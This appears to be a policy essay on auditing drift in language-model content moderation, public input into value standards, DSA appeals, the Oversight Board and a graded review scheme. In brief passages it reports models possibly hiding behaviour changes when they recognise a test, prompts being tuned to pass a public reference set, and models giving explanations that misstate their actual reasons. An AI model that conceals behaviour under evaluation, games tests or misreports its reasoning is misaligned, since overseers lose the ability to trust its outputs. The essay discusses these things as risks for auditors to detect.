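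The comparison of conference reviews in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* tested prompts and model versions separately. It found that changing the instructions or the software around the model moved any one version's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. Telling the models that about 30% of papers are accepted did not close the gap.

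The two versions of Claude Opus still ranked the papers in a fairly similar order, with a correlation of 0.73. A platform in that position could restore many of its old verdicts by moving its cut-off score, but no cut-off would restore them if the order itself had changed.

*RADE*'s measure misses a change in the reasons for a verdict if the verdict stays the same. A fixed reference set also contains no slang or controversies that arose after it was compiled, so *RADE* pairs it with a fresh one. If only ten of the 1,000 posts concern a particular religion, one changed verdict moves the result for those posts by ten percentage points. A platform should therefore include extra posts on subjects where it expects disputes, but it should then not treat the overall percentages as estimates for its whole feed.

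### Secret posts and old labels

If the whole reference set were public, a developer could adjust the prompt until the model judged those 1,000 posts correctly, while its verdicts on other posts drifted. A model might also have seen the posts in training. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the first author of each of 27 papers from the title alone, and it gave no wrong names. An earlier version accepted all 11 already decided papers that it said it recognised, compared with an expected 5. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) raises the more troubling possibility that a model that recognises a test may hide a change in its behaviour.

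A platform could publish 300 of the posts, so that people can see how it applies its rules, and keep 700 secret. Each year it could publish 100 of the secret posts and replace them with new ones. But a platform that picks its own secret posts can pick easy ones, so an outside auditor should choose and hold them. Testing a model on a supplier's computers means sending the supplier the posts. A contract can forbid the supplier to train on them, but it is safer for the auditor to run a downloadable model on its own machines.

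A platform can measure drift without deciding which verdicts are right. *A Calibrated Instrument* makes this point about using one model to grade another's behaviour, where the grader's biases largely cancel out if it scores both versions. But the platform needs human labels to decide whether a change is an improvement, and those labels go out of date when an insult becomes a nickname or a news story gives an old joke a new meaning. British viewers, for example, became slightly more accepting of cannabis at 12A. A model trained on recent text might follow them, and it would then seem to be getting worse if judged by labels from ten years earlier.

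Every year, the platform can ask two separate groups of new people to label 200 of the posts without seeing the old labels. It needs two groups because careful people disagree even when opinion hasn't changed. It should keep the old and new labels, with dates. If this year's groups differ from each other on 30 posts, and each differs from last year's labels on about 32, opinion has probably not changed much. If each differs from the old labels on 70, opinion has probably changed, and someone has to decide whether the standard should change too.

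### Who writes the standard

At the AI companies, mostly employees decide what the standard says. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, and thank colleagues and external reviewers for their comments. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that the document does not specify who has to approve changes to it. At OpenAI, anyone on the staff can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from several departments approves it. These documents govern how chatbots behave, but a platform that wrote value definitions for ranking would also have to choose who decides.

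Both companies have also tried asking the public. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, collected rules for a chatbot from Americans and, with Anthropic, trained a model on them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's preferences with the Model Spec. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, which involved Microsoft and other companies, was closer to a citizen panel. According to Stanford FSI, it used Deliberative Polling, in which a group meant to represent the public discusses a subject in depth before giving its views.

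| Exercise | Participants | Method | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| British film guidelines, 2023 | 12,000 people | Surveys, screenings and discussions | The board changed its guidelines |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 American adults | They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes | Researchers trained an experimental model on the winning rules |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries | Each ranked four answers to at least five requests | OpenAI adopted some changes, and postponed or rejected others |
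| Forum on AI agents, 2025 | 503 people in India and the United States | Online discussion | Stanford reported the participants' views |

In the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a model on the public's rules, though it was not a model that millions of people used. It showed less social bias than a model trained on Anthropic's own rules and did equally well in mathematics and language. The researchers did not directly measure how closely either model followed its rules.

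Software sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. This method stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it can leave divisive questions without a rule. If 85% of one group and 30% of the other wanted a model to disapprove of adultery, the rule would score about 0.26 and fail. The opposite rule would probably fail too, and the model would fall back on whatever attitude to adultery it had picked up in training.

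OpenAI asked people about particular answers rather than general principles, much as the British board shows people clips. This is probably the better method, since people can easily agree that a model should be fair and then disagree about what is fair. When a model applied the Model Spec, its judgments matched the participants' about 80% of the time. The differences were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, the kinds of subject where a value test matters most. OpenAI chose the requests, wrote the proposed changes and decided which to accept, without asking the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views.

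*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) suggests marking each rule as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that disagreements are visible in the text. The paper also simulates a process in which citizens keep revising the rules, which held up even when half the citizens acted in bad faith. But the simulation assumed that three-quarters of the people on the deciding body meant well, and a government or company that picks those people can make that assumption false.

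### Fixed terms and separate jobs

Fixed terms would make it harder to apply the kind of political pressure that two heads of India's film board complained of. A member who serves five years and cannot be reappointed has less to fear from making an unpopular decision and cannot win another term by making a popular one. The terms should end in different years, so that one government or chief executive cannot replace everyone at once. Staggering the terms slows political capture but does not prevent it, because a government that stays in power for ten years will still fill every seat.

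It also helps if the people who write the standard do not apply it to individual posts, because someone who does both can adjust the rule to fit the case. Separation is not always necessary, since the British board does both jobs and most parents are satisfied with it. But the board consults thousands of people before it changes its guidelines, while a platform can change a prompt in an afternoon.

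Policy prompts make it hard to separate the policy writer's job from the engineer's. Palla and colleagues expect policy writers to learn how models respond to wording, and engineers to shape policy as they edit prompts. They recommend that the two groups work more closely together, which is probably the best way to get a prompt that works. But an engineer who rewords a sentence to fix one false alarm may change the standard without meaning to.

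The reference set can help determine which prompt changes need approval. In the invented example, repeat runs differed on about 20 posts. Engineers could reword the prompt freely as long as they changed no more verdicts than that and the changes didn't lean in one direction. The people responsible for the standard would have to approve any other change and publish the new text.

### Letting users choose the weights

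When people disagree about values, a platform can also let them choose how much weight their feed gives to each value. Users who respect tradition and users who find it stifling can then read different feeds without having to agree on what everyone should see. This protects against capture too, because a government that wanted to change everyone's feed would have to override choices that people remember making.

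Letting users adjust their feeds with value sliders protects only those who make a choice, and the short experiments with these sliders cannot show how many people would use them in daily life. OpenAI acknowledges that "the defaults of a model are powerful", and the same is likely to be true of a feed. If nine users in ten never touch the sliders, whoever sets the default decides what those nine see. The default therefore needs the same public input and checks for drift as any other standard, and the platform should publish the share of users who keep it.

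Children need different treatment. A 12-year-old should not be able to make the feed show more posts that encourage self-harm, whatever value they seem to express. That limit is based on harm, and a slider should not affect it. OpenAI similarly lets users change its defaults but not its hard rules, and adds further safeguards for users under 18. Parents could set the remaining weights for a young child. This is more doubtful for a 16-year-old, since a parent who turns down every post that accepts homosexuality may be hiding those posts from a gay son. The son might not know that his feed reflects his parent's values.

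Weights also cannot bring back posts that the platform removed before ranking or never picked as candidates for the feed, because those posts have no score to raise. An auditor with access to both groups could label a sample from each and compare them with the ranked posts. If 5% of all posts strongly expressed equality but only 1% of the ranked posts did, a user who set the weight on equality to its maximum would still be choosing from that 1%.

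## Reasons, appeals and outside review for machine verdicts

An author can learn the rule from a published standard, but if a model misreads his post, he also needs a way to find out, object and get the post back. *Freedman v. Maryland*, a test case that a Baltimore cinema owner brought against his state's film censors, established that a censor must prove its case, decide quickly and answer to a court. The ruling binds American governments, not platforms, but it is a good checklist for any system that bans posts for their values.

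### *Freedman* applied to a model

Suppose a platform removes posts that mock religious believers, and a model flags a comedian's joke. If the platform has the burden of proof, it must point to the words that mock believers, and the joke stays up if careful readers could take it either way. The model's score doesn't count as proof, because it is what the comedian disputes. If the comedian has the burden, he must prove that he wasn't mocking anyone, which is close to impossible.

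A joke about this morning's news needs a decision within a day or two. What happens if nobody decides matters just as much. Under *Freedman*, an exhibitor could show the film if the censor did nothing. A platform that copied this rule would restore every post removed automatically unless a person confirmed the removal in time.

Courts can't review a million verdicts a day, but whoever hears an appeal must at least be able to reach a different answer. Running the same model again does little to ensure this, because it will usually repeat its mistakes. India's abolished film tribunal, whose members watched the film themselves, is a better example.

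### What European law requires

In 2018 a group of civil-society organisations and scholars published the Santa Clara Principles, a voluntary code under which platforms would publish figures on what they remove, tell each affected user the reason, and offer an appeal to someone who had no part in the first decision. Meta endorsed the principles that year, according to the Lebanese digital-rights group SMEX (2026). This summer SMEX was still asking Meta for clear criteria and detailed explanations when the company removes accounts.

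The EU has made similar demands binding. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a platform that restricts a post as illegal or against its terms must send the author a statement of reasons covering what it decided, the rule and facts it relied on, whether it used automation, and how to object. The author then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Article 20, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reprints, requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

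That last rule covers only the complaint, so a model may still make the first decision alone. The rule also sets no standard for how closely anyone must read the post. A platform might argue that having an employee approve a model's recommendations all day meets the requirement.

An author who loses can go to court or to a certified out-of-court settlement body, which normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must cooperate with the settlement body in good faith but does not have to accept its decision.

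The Digital Services Act mostly leaves the choice of values to the platforms, though they must take fundamental rights into account. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms, and the rest dealt with content that someone had reported as illegal.

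### Does a lower ranking count?

The Act requires a platform to give a statement of reasons when it demotes a post for being illegal or for breaking the platform's terms, but not when it demotes a post on other grounds. The Commission confirms that users can challenge a "shadow ban".

Suppose two platforms both give "contempt for religion" a negative weight, and the demoted authors lose the same number of readers on each. One platform has a rule against such contempt in its terms, so it must notify every author it demotes. The other describes the weight as one of many ranking signals. It has to explain the main signals in its terms, but it probably doesn't have to tell any author that his post scored badly.

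Privacy law may fill part of the gap. In September, Europe's data protection authorities adopted the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), under which showing someone particular content through a recommender system may count as an automated "decision", notably when it can have serious consequences. People can generally demand human involvement in such decisions. But because the guidelines concern what a user sees, they apply more readily to readers than to authors.

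Even where users have a clear right to challenge a demotion, the means of doing so are very new. Appeals Centre Europe, a settlement body based in Ireland, began accepting disputes about demotion only in March, so it has no results on them yet, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). On 30 November the Commission made a set of promises by Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Facebook and Instagram users who challenge a removal or demotion will, for the first time, get a text box to explain their case and be able to attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) calls the changes superficial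 because they leave problems such as wrongful account bans unsolved.

### How often appeals succeed

The figures for the second half of 2025 come from Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which adds up numbers from the very large platforms' official reports.

| Type of review | Period | Decisions | Against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms' own complaint systems | First two years of the Act | 165 million | 30% |
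| The same, very large platforms | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| Settlement bodies (Facebook, Instagram, TikTok) | January to June 2025 | Over 1,800 disputes | 52% of closed cases |
| Settlement bodies, very large platforms | July to December 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, after seeing the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, without seeing it | April 2025 to March 2026 | 7,378 | All, by default |

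TikTok reversed 46.2% of appealed decisions and YouTube 9.6%. YouTube may decide better the first time, or it may be less willing to admit a mistake, so reversal rates like these can't be used to rank the platforms. They also don't measure the error rate of moderation as a whole, because people choose which decisions to appeal. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and reported no outcomes.

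Maynard suggests that the 85.5% could mean that only strong cases reach that stage, or that platforms judge their own decisions too leniently. Default decisions are a more likely explanation. If a platform doesn't send Appeals Centre Europe the disputed content within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user without seeing it. The centre ruled against platforms in 88% of its decisions, including these defaults, which is close to Maynard's figure.

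The 59% figure is also easy to misread, because nearly three-quarters of the cases behind it came from people who wanted someone else's post removed. When users wanted their own posts restored, the centre agreed with them 52% of the time.

A default decision resembles *Freedman* because the side that fails to make its case loses. But the centre's decisions aren't binding, so a user can win by default and stay banned. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended accounts. The centre's head told Courthouse News that platforms often blame "operational limitations".

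A sensible reform would bind platforms to a default only when it restores a post or an account. This would follow *Freedman*, whose default always favoured the speaker. About 1,100 of the defaults concerned posts that a platform had left up, so making every default binding would have removed posts that the centre had never reviewed.

The centre was also slow, taking 65 days on average, which is far too long for a post about the news. Few users get that far. They filed about one out-of-court dispute for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided.

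### Who pays the settlement bodies

Eleven certified bodies now compete for cases. All are free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) argue in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that this rewards quantity over quality. The system grew partly out of a laboratory experiment in which outside review made moderators more accurate. In that experiment, complainants paid a fee that was refunded only if they won, and the platform had to obey the ruling. The final law made rulings non-binding and user fees optional, and competition then drove the fees to zero. Hungary's body, the last to charge users, dropped its fee of about 10 euros in March 2026.

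Sullivan and his co-authors work with a group of platforms that would save money if fewer people complained. Their point about incentives is still reasonable, but a post is seldom worth money to its author. Even a small fee would therefore discourage people with good cases from complaining, much as legal costs discouraged cinemas from going to court over a single film.

Appeals Centre Europe's independence from Meta is a concern because it started with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board, as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society notes. Its results show no obvious favouritism towards the company. Among the decisions it reviewed, it overturned 55% of Facebook's removals and 71% of Instagram's decisions to leave a post up.

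The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which outside researchers completed this autumn, found that the system works but is still developing. The problems it identified include fees, the exchange of case information and whether platforms carry out decisions.

### The Oversight Board

Meta created and funds the Oversight Board, which began choosing cases in 2020. Its decisions bind Meta, unlike those of the settlement bodies. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes three kinds of decision: standard decisions after a full review, summary decisions when Meta changes its mind after the Board picks a case, and expedited decisions in emergencies. The Board's broader recommendations are not binding. It reported in December 2025 that it had made more than 300 and that Meta had carried out 75% of them.

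The Board's review is also broader than a settlement body's. Appeals Centre Europe checks whether a platform followed its own policies, including their exceptions. The Board also applies Meta's stated values and international human rights law, and has overturned a removal that complied with Facebook's rules. This matters for a value test because someone whose post plainly breaks a rule against approving of adultery has nothing to gain from a reviewer who can only apply that rule.

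In June 2026 the Oversight Board upheld a permanent Instagram ban on an account that had threatened a journalist, but told Meta to disclose what part automation plays in such bans and to prioritise borderline cases for human review, Particle News reports. That month it also ordered Meta to remove a sexualised deepfake. According to MLex's *Meta must bolster moderation of deepfakes of non-public figures, Oversight Board says* (2026), the Board was concerned that people who are not public figures often have to report such videos themselves. In a case about antisemitic content that Meta had missed, the Board repeated its request that Meta publish its internal audits of how accurate its reviewers and automated systems are.

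SMEX points out that the journalist in the Instagram case had to use her contacts inside Meta to get anyone to review the threats. Most users have no such contacts, and the Board hears too few cases to make up for that. One of its cases this year is numbered 2026-021, which suggests a few dozen cases a year. The digital-rights group EFF accepts that automation spares human moderators some horrific material, but finds that many of the safeguards people have long asked for still don't exist.

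Carozza and Nossel (2025), two of the Oversight Board's members, reply in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* that Meta is the only social media company to have accepted meaningful outside oversight. They have an obvious interest, but the comparison with other companies is fair. In its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Meta also claims to be better at telling users about enforcement, with notification rates up 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram in a year. Those gains matter more than any single ruling because they reach people whose cases the Board will never hear.

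### Accuracy or legitimacy?

In *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024), Tao Huang argues that researchers worry too much about whether AI moderators are accurate. Platforms have power over speech but are not elected, so their moderation has to be legitimate, meaning that people can justify and accept it. In easy cases, such as obvious spam, legitimacy mostly requires correct, fast and open decisions. In hard cases, people disagree about the correct answer, so the platform has to give them good reasons and a fair chance to take part.

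Huang argues that a case can be hard because the facts are complicated, the rule is vague, the rule's wording conflicts with its purpose, or several rules apply at once. Even expert judges disagree about such cases. In the twenty years to June 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court decided 43 free-speech cases, and 26 of them had dissents. Huang would therefore use language models more as assistants than as judges, to pick out hard cases, explain decisions and gather context for human reviewers.

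The argument applies well to value tests because so many of their cases are hard. It also shows a weakness in overall accuracy scores. As Huang notes, a system that is right 99.99% of the time is still unfair if nearly all its mistakes fall on one minority.

But Huang goes too far in calling accuracy irrelevant in hard cases. A reviewer who attributes a quotation to the person who was criticising it has made a plain mistake, even if the rule is disputed. Separating hard cases from easy ones also takes accuracy. Huang suggests sending a case to people when the model is unsure or disagrees with a human moderator, but a model that confidently misses a joke will classify the case as easy.

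A fair hearing can also make a bad rule easier to accept without improving it. If the platform has already banned approval of adultery, an author can explain himself at length and still lose, so he needed a say when the platform was writing the rule.

### Does the explanation show why?

Language models can write a statement of reasons for every verdict at little cost, which Huang counts among their main strengths. He also concedes that these explanations can be convincing but misleading.

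Evidence from 2025 supports the concession. In the Wikipedia tests by Dai and colleagues, GPT-4.1 often gave an article's length as the reason for refusals that length alone can't explain, and OpenAI warned that its moderation model's reasoning can misstate the policy. These are good reasons not to treat an explanation as a record of how the model decided, though they don't show how often moderation verdicts come with false explanations.

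A reviewer can test a model's explanation by changing the post and running it again. If the stated reason for demoting a post is the word "superstition", the reviewer can replace that word. If the verdict stays the same, the word wasn't necessary to the verdict. The reviewer can also change something the explanation leaves out, such as the name of a political party. If that changes the verdict, the explanation omitted something important. The reviewer should run each version several times, because verdicts can vary by chance.

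An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't show what caused the verdict. Judges' written reasons may not reveal everything that influenced them, but a higher court can check whether those reasons support the ruling. A platform should likewise have to defend the facts and the rule it cites in its statement of reasons. If they don't justify the removal, the platform should restore the post, however the model reached its verdict.

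### What 190,000 disagreements mean

In the Alexandria tests, the model's verdicts on whether a post expressed a value matched the average human rating about 81% of the time. At that rate, about 190,000 out of one million daily verdicts would differ from the human rating.

Most of these mismatches would not be wrongful actions. In many, the model would fail to detect a value that people saw, and nothing would happen to the post. In others, it would detect a value that nobody had given any weight. People also disagree with each other, so a different group of raters would produce a different set of 190,000 mismatches. The rate in a real feed could be higher or lower. Some of the 810,000 matching verdicts could also be wrongful, if the raters had the same bias as the model or the rule was bad.

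Nobody knows in advance which verdicts differ, so people would have to label all million posts to find them all. At 30 seconds each, that would take about 8,300 hours, or more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

Suppose instead that the platform restricts 20,000 of the million posts and that 2,000 of those break no published rule (these numbers are invented). If 5% of the 2,000 authors appeal and win, the platform restores 100 posts and leaves 1,900 restricted. The authors who appeal may also have more time or confidence than the others, so the platform learns little about the others from their appeals.

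A random audit of 1,000 restricted posts would find about 100 wrongful restrictions and show that the true rate is probably between 8% and 12%. The audit would cover posts by people who would never complain or who don't know that their posts were restricted. But it would restore only wrongly restricted posts in the sample, and it would miss posts that the platform should have restricted unless the auditors sampled those separately.

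A ruling that binds similar cases can correct more mistakes. If 600 of the 2,000 mistakes happened because the model mistook quotations for the author's own words, one ruling could reverse all 600. Without such a ruling, the same mistake can recur. Meta had added a Colombian cartoon about police violence to a bank of forbidden images, so its software kept removing copies. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Oversight Board took the case. Robertson reported in *The Meta Oversight Board says Facebook’s automated image takedowns are broken* that the Board criticised Meta for this in 2022.

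Matching copies of a cartoon is much easier than deciding whether two jokes show the same contempt. A binding ruling also spreads a reviewer's mistakes as efficiently as corrections. The ruling should therefore state the facts it depended on, so that an author can argue that his post is different.

### A graded scheme

The three methods work best together, with more effort going into the actions that do most damage. For value tests, a platform could use these levels:

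| Action | What the platform must show | Who decides | If the author objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal or account ban | A clear breach of a published rule | Two people who read the post separately and agree, before anything happens to it | An outside reviewer gives a binding ruling within a week, or the post returns |
| Lower ranking for everyone | A breach is more likely than not | A model, with daily random audits | A person decides within two days, or the penalty ends |
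| Public label or warning | The label is a fair description | A model | A person checks it within a week |
| Ranking by a reader's own weights | The reader chose the weights | A model | A person can correct the value label, but not the reader's choice |

The two readers would not see each other's answers or the model's verdict. If they disagreed, the post would stay up. Some posts that most people find offensive would stay up too, but a rule that two careful readers apply differently is too uncertain to justify a ban. Threats and child abuse images fall under harm tests, so the platform should hide them at once and review them afterwards.

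A platform that issues a million verdicts a day would need roughly 31 full-time reviewers. This estimate assumes that those verdicts lead to 500 proposed removals, 100 objections to demotions and 200 objections to labels, and that a careful reading takes ten minutes. If two people read each proposed removal and each of 100 audited posts, and one person reads each objection, the work takes 250 hours a day, two-thirds of it on removals. At the same rates, a platform with 100 million verdicts a day would need about 2,700 reviewers, even if the audit stayed the same size. Outside reviewers would cost extra. Removals would also take longer, and more people would have to read distressing material.

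The scheme also gives platforms a reason to cheat. Demotion needs far less human work than removal, so a company could save money by ranking a post so low that nobody sees it. The level of review should therefore depend on the penalty's effect. If a penalty cuts a post's expected audience by more than, say, 90%, the platform should have to treat it as a removal. Only the platform has the data to estimate that loss, so auditors would need access to its ranking system.
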